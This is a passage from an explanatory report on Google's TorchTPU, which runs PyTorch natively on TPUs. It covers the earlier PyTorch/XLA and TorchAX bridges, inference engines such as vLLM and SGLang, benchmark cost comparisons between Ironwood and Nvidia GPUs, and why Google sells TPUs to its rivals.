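This gave XLA a graph to work on, but it took away the eager execution that PyTorch programmers were used to. According to *Introducing TorchTPU*, programmers also had to add code marking the parts that XLA should compile, then wait a long time for compilation. PyTorch/XLA later added an experimental eager mode in version 2.4.

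When a program uses many chips, PyTorch usually runs a separate process for each one. These processes often differ slightly; for example, the first may also write a log. Basile, Ko and colleagues at Google write that PyTorch/XLA supported only programs in which every process ran the same code, so developers had to find and remove such differences.

Some users had worse experiences. In April 2026, a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, described training research models with PyTorch/XLA as "a mess of undocumented behavior and bugs", including a run that hung without any error message after eight hours. Another commenter wrote that engineers could not trust the tools, however fast the chip was. Two forum comments are weak evidence, but Lee Howes, an engineering lead at Google, also said that getting access to TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult", according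 to The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier*.

The second bridge, TorchAX, translated PyTorch into JAX while the program ran. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that a TorchAX tensor was a JAX array that looked like a PyTorch tensor. When the program called a PyTorch operation, TorchAX intercepted the call and replaced it with one or more JAX operations.

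That gave PyTorch users access to JAX's well-tested TPU software, but the translation was awkward in places. For example, PyTorch programs update a language model's KV cache in place as it grows with each token, whereas a JAX function has to take the old cache as an input and return a new one. Inference software therefore had to pass the weights and the cache explicitly at each step. It also had to bypass PyTorch's own compiler, because JAX already handled compilation. An engineer looking for a bug might have to understand both frameworks and the layer between them.

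### One operation's path through TorchTPU

With TorchTPU, the same program runs without JAX in between. A short example, adapted from Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU*, multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices:

```
x = torch.randn((4, 4), device="tpu")
y = torch.ones((4, 4), device="tpu")
result = torch.matmul(x, y).cpu()
```

The call to `torch.matmul` goes through these steps:

1. PyTorch turns the call into one or more operations from ATen, its internal library of basic tensor operations.
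2. The dispatcher, the part of PyTorch that picks the code for each operation, checks which device holds x and y. If they were on an Nvidia GPU, it would pick CUDA code. Since they are on a TPU, it picks TorchTPU's.
3. TorchTPU describes the multiplication in StableHLO, a standard format for tensor operations that XLA can read.
4. XLA turns this description into instructions for the TPU. TorchTPU keeps the result in a cache, so it does not have to compile the same operation again for matrices of the same size.
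5. The TPU multiplies the matrices. Python does not wait for it and goes on to the next line, until `.cpu()` asks for a copy of the result in the host computer's ordinary memory.

The dispatcher can find TorchTPU in the second step because PyTorch has a slot called PrivateUse1, which its developers reserved for chips that PyTorch does not support itself. A chip's maker can register its own tensors, memory management and operations there, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. The rest of PyTorch then treats the TPU much as it treats a GPU, and x and y are ordinary PyTorch tensors.

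Only the upper part of the software is new. XLA still compiles the code, as it does for JAX, so TorchTPU benefits from years of work on Google's own models. TorchTPU also handles processes that differ slightly. It lets each one run its own code but separates out the steps where chips exchange data, so that those steps still match.

### Running operations one at a time or together

TorchTPU has three eager modes, and programmers can also compile the whole model in advance with `torch.compile`.

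| Mode | How operations run | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debug | One at a time, and Python waits for each to finish | Finding the line that causes an error |
| Strict (the default) | One at a time, but Python carries on without waiting | Everyday development |
| DeferAndFuse | After a short delay, in groups | More speed without changing the program |
| `torch.compile` | As a whole graph, compiled beforehand | Production use and the highest speed |

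Grouping operations saves time mainly because the chip reads and writes its memory less often. For example, a program might double every number in a one-gigabyte table, add 1 to each, and replace negative results with zero. In Strict mode, each operation reads one gigabyte and writes another, so the three operations transfer six gigabytes in total, which takes an Ironwood chip about 0.8 milliseconds. If TorchTPU fuses the three operations, the chip reads each number once, does all three calculations and writes the result, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds. Real programs gain less because they also contain large matrix multiplications. Van Greunen and colleagues put DeferAndFuse at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of Strict mode.

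With `torch.compile`, a PyTorch tool called TorchDynamo follows the Python code and captures its operations as a graph. TorchTPU translates the graph into StableHLO, and XLA compiles it as one program. On a GPU, `torch.compile` normally uses the Inductor and Triton compilers instead. Google chose XLA partly because it is good at overlapping calculation with communication, so the matrix units can keep working while chips exchange results.

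TorchTPU's compiled path uses XLA, not Triton. Many people moving from GPUs have written parts of their models by hand in Triton, and they have to rewrite those parts or use standard operations instead.

### What changing "cuda" to "tpu" achieves

For a model made of standard operations, the change can be as small as this:

```
model.to("cuda")    # before: run on an Nvidia GPU
model.to("tpu")     # after: run on a TPU
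```

At its release, TorchTPU supported about 450 ATen operations. These are enough for the main kinds of neural network, in both inference and training, because PyTorch builds many of its other operations from them. Google had also checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, run without modification.

This is good evidence that the basic software works, and a big improvement on PyTorch/XLA, but it is weaker evidence about the largest models. The most downloaded models include many small or old ones that fit easily on one chip, such as BERT for text and ResNet for images. A model with hundreds of billions of weights needs many chips, and someone has to decide how to divide it among them. A model that runs may still be slow. The TorchTPU team says that changing the one word won't give a TPU's peak speed, because a program's matrix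 sizes, operations and way of dividing the work may suit GPUs better.

Matrix sizes are the clearest example. Transformers, the models behind chatbots, have many "attention heads", which compute how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Each head uses short lists of numbers, often 64 or 128 long, but the systolic arrays in an Ironwood chip are 256 cells wide. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that a head of size 128 fills at most half of the array, and one of size 64 at most a quarter. XLA fills the remaining cells with zeros, which take as long to multiply as any other number. A GPU has smaller matrix units, so a head of size 64 wastes almost no capacity.

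The loss affects only the attention calculations, so the model as a whole does not slow to a quarter of its possible speed. But it is hard to avoid in a finished model, because developers choose the head size before training. Meta can pick a size that suits TPUs for its next model, but a company that downloads someone else's model, such as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with its head size of 64, has to accept that size or pay for software that packs the numbers more efficiently.

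When the sizes fit and specialists have prepared the program, TorchTPU can be efficient. In Google's tests, training Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, reached up to 52 percent of the chips' peak speed, 智东西 reports. Speed also rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192 of them. Google ran these tests with TorchTitan, a PyTorch training program that it and Meta had adapted to TPUs, so a newcomer's own code would probably run less efficiently at first.

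### How SGLang and vLLM moved off JAX

Companies serve large language models with an inference engine such as SGLang or vLLM rather than with plain PyTorch. Developers originally built both engines with PyTorch for Nvidia's GPUs, then relied on JAX to make them run on TPUs.

vLLM's first TPU version used PyTorch/XLA. Its developers had trouble with low-level tuning and with the way vLLM splits work between processes, so they moved to JAX, which had better TPU support. The second version ran a JAX copy of a model if somebody had written one, and otherwise used TorchAX to translate the PyTorch original.

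SGLang's developers wrote a separate engine in JAX. LMSYS's *SGLang-Jax* (2025) describes how they had to rebuild features, including speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses at once. They also had to add a special form of attention for checking the guesses on a TPU. Whenever the main SGLang gained a feature, TPU users had to wait for someone to rewrite it in JAX.

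In October 2026, Google released versions of the vLLM and SGLang engines that run on TorchTPU. It developed the vLLM version with Inferact, a startup that works on vLLM, and the SGLang version with RadixArk. Both keep their engine's normal scheduler, cache manager and interface, and most models run from the same PyTorch code as on a GPU. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Meta uses the TorchTPU version of SGLang in production.

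| | Before | Since October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM | The normal engine, with models in JAX or translated by TorchAX | The normal engine, with models in PyTorch |
| SGLang | A separate engine in JAX, with its own copies of models | The normal engine, with models in PyTorch |
| The most demanding calculations | Hand-written TPU code | Hand-written TPU code |

The last row is the same in both columns because PyTorch's standard operations are too slow for the most important parts of a large model. Programmers replace these parts with kernels, small programs that each perform one calculation and are written to suit a particular chip. For TPUs, they mostly write kernels in Pallas, which is part of JAX. The new engines therefore still use JAX, but people who only want to serve or modify a model no longer need to know it.

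Keeping Pallas means existing kernels remain useful. Ibarra and colleagues expect most of them to move to TorchTPU easily, though programmers may have to adjust and test the code around them.

### Tuning Muse Spark Open for Ironwood

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). By 5 November, RadixArk had the model running on Ironwood with the new SGLang, well enough to submit results to AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark of how cheaply chips serve AI agents. Shan and colleagues judged the cost competitive with that of Nvidia's GPUs, though the model was designed for GPUs.

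The model is a harder test of the software than most of the 5,000 from Hugging Face for several reasons, including its design. Sizes that work well on GPUs can leave a TPU's arrays partly empty.

Another is the format of the weights. RadixArk used weights in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, but Ironwood has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so the software must convert the weights to a larger format before the chip can multiply them. A model with 100 billion weights still takes up only about 50 gigabytes at four bits, compared with 100 at eight, so the chip can read it in roughly half the time if it converts the weights after reading them. But it cannot do the arithmetic any faster than with eight-bit weights, whereas a recent Nvidia GPU can.

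AgentX also simulates agents that work through long tasks in many steps. Each new request repeats most of the previous text, so the engine has to keep many stored results ready. Google Cloud says the new engines keep the results in current use in the TPU's fast memory and move older ones to the host computer, then can fetch them back.

Meta released the model with inference kernels written in Helion, a kernel language from the PyTorch project. Helion can produce code for several kinds of chips, including Pallas code for TPUs, so the model is easier to move than it would be with CUDA kernels, which work only on Nvidia's chips. The kernels may still need different settings on each chip, because the best way to divide a calculation depends on the chip's memory and matrix units.

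Three weeks is fast for this work, but RadixArk was an unusual customer. It had already worked on the TPU version of SGLang for months, and it seems to have had help from Google. RadixArk's November post about the tuning lists Wangyuan Zhang as one of its five authors, and Ibarra and colleagues thank a Wangyuan Zhang at Google for work on TPU performance. A company without such connections could use the finished result for Muse Spark Open, but would probably need much longer to do the same for its own model.

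Work on other models shows how much tuning affects speed. Between April and June 2026, Google took a working version of Qwen 3.5, a large Chinese open model, and made it about 3.1 times faster at generating text and about 4.7 times faster at processing prompts on Ironwood. Liang, Goel and Singh, in *Inside the optimization of Mistral 3 large inference on Ironwood*, report a smaller gain of up to 48 percent on a French model.

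Gains like these usually come from many separate changes:

- **Packing the cache.** In one setup, half of the space for the KV cache held only padding, because the data did not fit the chip's 128-wide memory layout. Turning the data around doubled the usable space. With 128 requests at a time, the chips produced 16.5 percent more tokens, and the typical wait for an answer to begin fell by 95 percent because requests no longer had to queue for memory.
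- **Reading ahead.** A chip can fetch the next block of data while it works on the current one, but only if it has room for both. On a very small Qwen model, engineers cut the size of the block being processed to a quarter. This left room to read ahead and raised the speed of generating text by 49 percent.
- **Combining steps.** In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips send each token to its experts, do the calculations and collect the results. LMSYS's *Optimizing Ling-2.6-1T on TPU with SGLang-JAX* (2026) describes a kernel that does all three and moves some data while calculating with the rest. It cut the time for this part of prompt processing from 5.16 to 2.42 milliseconds.

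All of this took detailed knowledge of the chip. None of it would come from changing "cuda" to "tpu".

### What it still costs to leave CUDA

How hard it is to move depends mostly on how much of a company's software consists of standard PyTorch.

| What the company has | What it must do to use TPUs |
| --- | --- |
| Models made of standard PyTorch operations | Change the device name and test the results |
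| An open model served with vLLM or SGLang | Install the TPU version, if it covers the model |
| Its own kernels in CUDA or Triton | Rewrite them in Pallas or Helion |
| Models with sizes chosen for GPUs | Accept some waste, write special kernels or train a new model |
| Engineers who know Nvidia's tools | Teach them the TPU's |

Ibarra and colleagues say that preparing Qwen 3.5 for the new software took hundreds of hours of engineering. If it took 500 hours at $200 an hour, it cost $100,000, about the same as renting two Ironwood chips for a year at Google's three-year price. A 10 percent gain in speed would be worth nearly $5 million a year to a company with 1,000 chips, far more than the cost of tuning. A company with ten chips would gain less than $50,000 a year, so it would do better to stay with GPUs or choose a model that somebody else has already tuned.

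The amount of work varies a lot between models. A model whose sizes suit the TPU needs weeks of tuning, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Other models need new kernels just to match a GPU's performance. Few people can write good TPU kernels, so Google and its partners have reason to start with the models that fit best. Published benchmarks may favor those models, so a customer should be careful about judging its own prospects from them.

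**Changing input sizes** are also still a problem. XLA normally compiles a program for inputs of a fixed size, but prompts vary in length and the number of users changes constantly. Users would have to wait if XLA compiled a new version for every size, so engines prepare versions for a few sizes in advance and pad each input up to the next one. With versions for 256 and 512 tokens, a 300-token prompt is padded to 512, which wastes 41 percent of the work. Adding more versions reduces the waste but increases compile time.

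Padding also slows an engine down when it has few users. One part of the Qwen 3.5 software always prepared for the largest number of requests it might receive. When engineers made it prepare only for the number it had, the chips produced 8 percent more tokens in a test with 64 requests at a time. In April, Google was still working on a more general solution, in which XLA compiles one program for a range of sizes. According to its current documentation, programmers can set such ranges in `torch.compile` to reduce recompiling, which suggests that they still can't avoid it entirely.

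**New models** usually reach Nvidia's GPUs first. Ibarra and colleagues write that the developers of vLLM and SGLang put most of their release-day effort into Nvidia's chips and provide passable support for AMD's. In LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs*, SGLang's developers promise that new open models will run on TPUs the same day as on GPUs, and HardverFokusz.hu gives 2027 as the target. By autumn 2026, vLLM was further along on TPUs than SGLang. Inferact had the Chinese model Kimi K3 running on vLLM well enough for SemiAnalysis's November benchmark, about three months after SemiAnalysis first analyzed the model. SGLang still had only its compilation test with dummy weights.

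A delay of weeks is a problem for a company that wants to offer each new model as soon as it appears, but it hardly matters to one that uses the same model for a year. The delay is less of a risk for Meta than for most companies, because Meta knows the design of its own next model and can prepare the TPU version before release.

The complaints about hanging programs and missing documentation were about PyTorch/XLA, so they may not apply to TorchTPU. But TorchTPU was released as version 0.2.0, according to Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026), and developers usually give such low numbers to software they expect to change considerably. Large customers had already been using it in production, but they had Google's engineers available to help. It will take longer to find out how well it works for people who have only the documentation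 and a forum.

Google is trying to replace some of that expert help with AI. Its TPU agent suite, still a preview in late 2026, gives coding assistants such as Claude Code up-to-date information about TPUs. With the suite, an assistant can find operations that TorchTPU doesn't support, write and tune Pallas kernels, and compare a model's output on the TPU with its output on an ordinary processor, layer by layer. The comparison can reveal a faulty kernel that produces slightly wrong numbers without any error message. If such tools work well, the shortage of kernel specialists should matter less, and smaller customers would gain the most. The tools could also help companies move to other chips. Amazon opened a public test of TorchNeuron, its PyTorch software for Trainium chips, on the day Google released TorchTPU, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access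 to Its AI Chips* (2026).

TorchTPU also makes it easier to leave TPUs. A company that had rewritten its models in JAX would have to do a good deal of work to go back to PyTorch. With TorchTPU, the model stays in PyTorch, and the company can change "tpu" back to "cuda". It would lose its work on Pallas kernels but could keep kernels written in Helion. For Meta, which will run far more GPUs than TPUs for years, this flexibility probably matters more than the last few percent of speed.

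## Are TPUs cheaper or faster than Nvidia's GPUs?

In the best public tests of 2026, Google's Ironwood chip was usually no faster than Nvidia's GPUs, but it often produced more tokens per dollar for a company that owned it. The size of that advantage depends on how quickly users need answers, which number format the chips use and how much the buyer pays for the chips. A customer who rents Ironwood at Google's public prices pays several times the cost assumed in those tests.

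### How to work out the cost of a token

The cost of producing text depends on a chip's hourly price and on how many tokens it produces in that hour:

```
                            hourly price × 1,000,000
cost per million tokens  =  -------------------------
                            tokens per second × 3,600
```

A faster chip can cost more per token if its hourly price is high enough. For example, a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour and produces 500 tokens a second costs $1.11 per million tokens. Another that costs $3 an hour and produces 700 tokens a second costs $1.19 per million tokens. The second chip is 40 percent faster, but its hourly price is 50 percent higher.

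Many comparisons use performance per dollar, which is the inverse of cost per unit of work. If a chip produces 50 percent more tokens per dollar, the cost per token falls by a third, not by half.

"Tokens per second" can mean a chip's total output or the speed that one user sees. When a chip serves more users at once, its total output rises, but each user waits longer for every token. A fair comparison measures the chips' total output at the same speed per user. Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read, so higher speeds are useful mainly for AI agents and for models that reason at length before they answer.

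In October, Google gave a figure of about 700 tokens a second for vLLM on Ironwood in a comparison with Nvidia's GB200. That would be extremely fast for one user, but it could be quite ordinary as a chip's total output across many users. Readers can't judge cost from the figure without knowing the model, the number of users, the number of chips and the kind of tokens that Google counted.

### The InferenceX test of September 2026

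On 7 September, SemiAnalysis published the first results for Ironwood from outside Google, comparing the chip with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on InferenceX, its public inference benchmark. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, Ironwood and the B200 have nearly equal specifications, with 192 gigabytes of memory each and a peak of about 4.5 to 4.6 petaflops in FP8, an eight-bit number format.

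Ibarra and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.5 397B in FP8 on all three chips. The model has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each token. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The TPU ran vLLM on the new TorchTPU software.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
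| **At 20 tokens a second per user** | | | |
| Total tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Average wait for the answer to begin | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| **At 100 tokens a second per user** | | | |
| Total tokens per second per chip | about 1,860 | about 2,170 | about 2,270 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

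The hourly costs of the GPUs come from SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*. Ironwood's $1.21, the costs at the lower speed and the total outputs at the higher speed are calculated from the published results. All of these figures count both prompt and answer tokens, and about eight in nine are prompt tokens, so the costs are much lower than the cost of a million tokens of new text.

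The headline result, up to 50 percent better performance per dollar, comes from the lower speed, at which Ironwood produced 50.4 percent more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96 percent more than the B300. At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood's tokens were 19 percent cheaper than the B200's and 34 percent cheaper than the B300's.

Most of this advantage comes from Ironwood's lower assumed cost. At the lower speed, Ironwood produced only 5 percent more tokens than the B200, but its assumed hourly cost was 30 percent lower. At the higher speed, it produced about 14 percent fewer tokens than the B200 but was still cheaper per token. If owning an Ironwood chip costs about 23 percent more than SemiAnalysis estimates, the advantage over the B200 at the higher speed disappears.

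The best result is also for slow answers. A 1,000-token answer takes more than five seconds on average to begin, then about 50 seconds to finish at 20 tokens a second. When half of all answers had to be complete within 20 seconds, Ironwood cost $0.098 per million tokens and the B200 $0.106, a difference of only 8 percent. At around 30 seconds the B200 was slightly cheaper, and at longer times Ironwood was cheaper again.

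The larger advantage over the B300 partly reflects the use of an eight-bit test. The B300 improves on the B200 mainly through extra memory and faster four-bit arithmetic, and buyers pay for that faster arithmetic even though an eight-bit test doesn't use it.

Ironwood may also do well where electricity is scarce. heise estimates that Ironwood uses 1,000 watts and the B300 uses 1,400. Based on those estimates, Ironwood produced about 47 percent more tokens per watt at the lower speed and about 14 percent more at the higher one. These figures exclude the power used by cooling, networking and the host computers.

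### Why the test may flatter the TPU

SemiAnalysis called the results a preview. TorchTPU was still in private testing, so outsiders could not easily repeat the runs.

Google also chose which model and which prompt and answer lengths to tune for first. Without the roughly threefold gain from Google's tuning that spring, Ironwood would have produced only about half as many tokens per dollar as the B200. This estimate is rough because Google measured the gain with more simultaneous requests than this comparison used. But it suggests that a company whose model hasn't had such tuning could easily find TPUs more expensive than GPUs.

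SemiAnalysis is not neutral either. Ibarra and colleagues name SemiAnalysis among the firms working to improve the TPU's software, and their articles are openly enthusiastic about TPUs. But they also publish the results that favor Nvidia, which makes the results that favor TPUs easier to believe.

The requests were random text with nothing in common, so the inference engine had no stored results to reuse. The September test therefore measured how well the chips process new text, which is only part of what they do for an AI agent.

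Both sides also ran without two common ways of saving money: speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses ahead for the large one, and using separate chips to read prompts and write answers. Nvidia had a considerable lead in the second.

### What happens when Nvidia uses its best setup

Arithmetic usually limits how fast a chip processes a prompt, and memory limits how fast it generates an answer. If the same chips do both, a long prompt can delay answers already in progress. In disaggregated serving, one group of chips processes the prompts and passes the KV cache to another group that generates the answers. The operator can then tune each group for its job and resize it separately.

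Google had long done this for its own Gemini models, but in September its software for outside customers was not ready, partly because it lacked a fast way to move the cache between machines. Google has since released TPU Sync, a library that moves cached data and model weights between a TPU's memory, the host's memory, shared storage and the data center's network, according to InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs* (2026).

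Ibarra and colleagues therefore compared Ironwood without the split to Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, with the split. Ironwood was competitive when answers were very fast or very slow. At speeds in between, the GB300 produced about 30 percent more tokens per dollar. That comparison appears to use Google's own cost for the TPU, $1.03 an hour. At the $1.21 an outside buyer would pay, the GB300's lead would be just over 50 percent.

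The choice of Nvidia system can matter more than the choice between Nvidia and Google. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a million Qwen3.5 tokens, across three response speeds, at $0.008 to $0.034 on the B200 and $0.004 to $0.009 on the GB300 NVL72. The GB300 costs about a third more per hour, but tokens on the B200 cost two to almost four times as much. A TPU with a 50 percent advantage over the B200 would therefore still not beat the GB300.

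**Four-bit numbers** give Nvidia another advantage, because Ironwood cannot calculate with them directly. Nvidia kept its lead in September when its GPUs used four-bit numbers. Ibarra and colleagues consider it fairer to test both companies' chips with eight bits, because coarser rounding can make a model's answers worse. That is reasonable for comparing chips, but customers have no reason to pay for the extra precision if their users notice no difference.

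### The tests with AI agents in November

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name in August. The benchmark imitates AI agents working on long programming tasks, in which the text can reach a million tokens. More than 95 percent of the stored results can be reused, so performance depends heavily on how well a system keeps and moves its cache.

On 5 November, Shan and colleagues published AgentX results for Ironwood on four open models. This time, some of the TPU runs used llm-d, the program that coordinates many inference servers, to separate reading the prompt from writing the response.

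| Model | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Ahead of the GB300 in eight-bit form at every response speed, and about equal to the GB300 in four-bit form |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2 to 2.7 times those of the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in eight-bit form, but behind Nvidia in four-bit form |
| Kimi K3 | 1.15 to 2.5 times those of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, and competitive with the GB300 NVL72 |
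| Muse Spark Open | Competitive with Nvidia's GPUs |

These results are better for Google than the September ones because they include Nvidia's rack and a more realistic workload. They also use an outside customer's costs rather than Google's.

Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open had four-bit weights, which Ironwood could fetch quickly but had to convert before calculating.

Nvidia responded quickly, with engineers and AI agents working through nights and weekends on its Qwen3.5 result, according to Shan and colleagues. Its first new four-bit submission for the GB300 was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood using eight-bit numbers across most response speeds. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the same contest as roughly equal, unless the two statements refer to different speeds or software versions. They thought Nvidia could regain a slight lead with four-bit numbers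 but could not catch up with eight-bit numbers on certain models.

The chips' ranking could therefore change within weeks, without new hardware from either company. A lead of 10 or 20 percent in one month's benchmark matters little to a buyer who keeps chips for five years. A low purchase price is a more durable advantage, because later software doesn't change what the buyer paid.

### Google's cost, a buyer's cost and the rent

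SemiAnalysis' hourly costs are estimates of the total cost of ownership, which spreads the price of the hardware over its working life and adds running costs such as electricity. They assume a very large buyer. Applying several hourly prices to the same September result, at 20 tokens a second per user, changes the answer completely:

| Who pays | Price per Ironwood chip-hour | Cost per million tokens |
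| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, for its own chips | $1.03 | $0.031 |
| A large outside owner | $1.21 | $0.036 |
| A renter with a three-year commitment | $5.40 | $0.160 |
| A renter on demand | $12.00 | $0.356 |

Ironwood's advantage over the B200 rises from 50.4 to 76.7 percent when calculated at Google's own cost. The higher figure matters for Google's profits, but no customer can buy at cost.

Press reports do not always distinguish Google's cost of owning a TPU from an outside owner's. AlgeriaTech's *The Chip That Breaks the 4,600 Teraflop Barrier* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Ironwood costs about 44 percent less to own than Nvidia's GB200. That figure matches Google's own cost of $1.03 an hour, compared with SemiAnalysis's $1.86 for the GB200. For an outside owner, whose cost is $1.21 an hour, the saving is 35 percent.

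In this test, a million tokens cost $0.054 on an owned B200, about a third of what they cost on an Ironwood chip rented for three years. A fair comparison for renters uses rental prices for both chips, since renting a B200 also costs more than owning one. At Google's three-year price, Ironwood is cheaper at the lower response speed if a B200 rents for more than about $5.10 an hour, and at the higher speed if it rents for more than about $6.30. Large customers negotiate discounts on both chips, so these figures are only a starting point.

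Meta's proposed lease from Crux AI falls between ownership and ordinary rental. Crux would need at least $26 billion from Meta over five years to repay its loan, if the loan pays only for the first 500 megawatts. That is about $1.58 per chip-hour across 375,000 chips, before electricity and staff. At that price, leasing Ironwood would be more cost-effective than owning B200s at the lower speed in the September test, where the two break even at $1.82, but not at the higher speed, where they break even at $1.48.

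Meta may therefore save little or nothing on each token, and would be paying mainly to get the capacity sooner.

### Which is better for training?

The main public comparison is MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, but not the cost. The results of version 6.1 came out on 16 November 2026.

NVIDIA (2026) reports that its chips were the fastest on all seven tests and the only ones with results on every test. Google (2026) published ten results, some from Ironwood and some from the Nvidia GPUs it also rents out. The German technology site Hardwareluxx was more favorable to Google, claiming in the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) that Google is keeping pace.

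The fastest time can come from the largest machine, so Nvidia's clean sweep does not prove that its chips train models more cheaply, or even that each one is faster than a TPU. Nvidia's record for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, came from 10,240 GB300 GPUs, which beat a much smaller group of its newer chips.

Results from groups of equal size are more useful. On the same DeepSeek test, 1,024 GB300 GPUs took 8.03 minutes, which cost about $317 at SemiAnalysis' rate of $2.31 per GPU-hour. At an outside owner's rate of $1.21 per chip-hour, 1,024 Ironwood chips could run for just over 15 minutes for the same amount. Ironwood needs only a little over half the GB300's speed to match it on cost, if the owner can accept the longer wait.

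For a company racing to finish a new model, a delay may cost more than the chips. The company can often make up the time by using more TPUs, but only if Google has enough to sell.

### The newest chips

These tests mainly compare Ironwood with Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, was available from cloud companies around the world, while Google still listed the TPU 8t and 8i as "coming soon". A customer who needed chips immediately therefore had to compare Ironwood with Rubin.

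Nvidia has published several measures of Rubin's improvement over its predecessor, and they differ enormously:

| Kind of work | Improvement | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training seven models (MLPerf Training) | 1.4 to 2 times | Speed per GPU |
| Serving AI agents (MLPerf Endpoints) | More than 10 times | Output per watt |
| Serving coding agents (Nvidia's own test) | Up to 30 times | Output per megawatt |
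| Serving coding agents (Nvidia's own test) | Up to 35 times | Reduction in cost per token |

The training figures are the easiest to interpret because they compare equal numbers of GPUs on the same task. On the DeepSeek test, 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes, about half as long as the same number of GB300s. Rubin is therefore cheaper than the GB300 for training that model if it costs less than about $4.48 per GPU-hour.

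*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports the result for agents in MLPerf Endpoints, a new inference benchmark. The still larger figures are Nvidia's own measurements, published in August in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). An improvement of "up to" 30 times usually describes the response speed at which the older system does worst, so the gain is probably much smaller at speeds the GB300 handles well.

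Even so, a fraction of that gain could eliminate Ironwood's advantage. If Ironwood and the GB300 produce about the same number of tokens per dollar, and Rubin does three times the work of a GB300, Rubin will be cheaper per token unless it also costs three times as much. InferenceX already includes Rubin, so direct comparisons with Ironwood should become easier to find.

Google's TPU 8i can do four-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood cannot. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, reports that Google says the 8i offers roughly 80 percent better performance per dollar than Ironwood. If that gain held in the September test, the cost of a million tokens at the higher speed would fall from $0.181 to about $0.10.

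In June, Spheron found no independent tests of the TPU 8i. Ibarra and colleagues expected the chip to compete with Nvidia's Rubin, but in September SemiAnalysis was still planning its first tests of it. There is no good basis for calling the new TPUs cheaper or more expensive than Rubin until someone tests them with customers' software and at customers' prices.

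## Why does Google sell scarce chips to its rivals?

Google does not have enough computing power for its own needs, yet it sells TPUs to companies whose AI models compete with Gemini. The most likely explanation is that Google is also short of the buildings, electricity and money needed to run more TPUs, and buyers supply all three.

Still, a TPU that goes to Anthropic cannot train Gemini or serve Google Cloud's other customers. On Alphabet's April 2026 call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

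### How Google divides its supply

When an analyst asked Pichai in April who gets computing power first, he began with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, needs to develop the most advanced models. Google then plans several years ahead for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud. In July he said that, within Google Cloud, businesses that use Gemini come before customers who want chips for their own software. For those customers, Google was increasingly looking to put TPUs in their own data centers or in those of ventures such as Crux AI.

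Pichai presented the sales as a way to leave more computing power for Gemini. That is true if, without the sales, Google would have had nowhere to put the chips or would not have ordered them. If it had space and power for them, each sale would leave Gemini with less.

There is some evidence that Google lacked the space. In July, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said Google would rent more capacity from other companies until its own was ready, even though this would slightly reduce the cloud business's profit margin. Pichai added that such capacity could be very expensive for a few months but was worth it to keep large customers for years. A company with empty, powered data centers would have installed its own TPUs there instead of selling them and renting someone else's machines. But Google had signed its first sales agreements by April, so by July it may also have been delivering chips it would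 rather have kept.

Google has never said what percentage of its TPUs it keeps, but its spending gives a rough idea. In each of the first two quarters of 2026, about 60 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers. If that share held in the third quarter, Google spent about $31 billion that quarter on servers it kept. That is more than Google Cloud's revenue for the quarter, of which TPU system sales were only a small part. But the $31 billion also includes Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary servers, and Google rents many of the TPUs it keeps to Anthropic, Meta and others. So Google keeps most of its TPUs, but Gemini may use a much smaller share.

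### The third quarter of 2026

Alphabet published its results for July to September on 28 October.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud revenue | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Google Cloud operating income | $3.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Alphabet's capital spending | $24.0 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Alphabet's cash from operations | $48.4 billion | $42.3 billion |
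| Alphabet's free cash flow | $24.5 billion | −$9.1 billion |

The cloud figures come from *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Haranas and Xinhua, 2026). The other figures come from Alphabet's release, as reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), or follow from the figures reported there.

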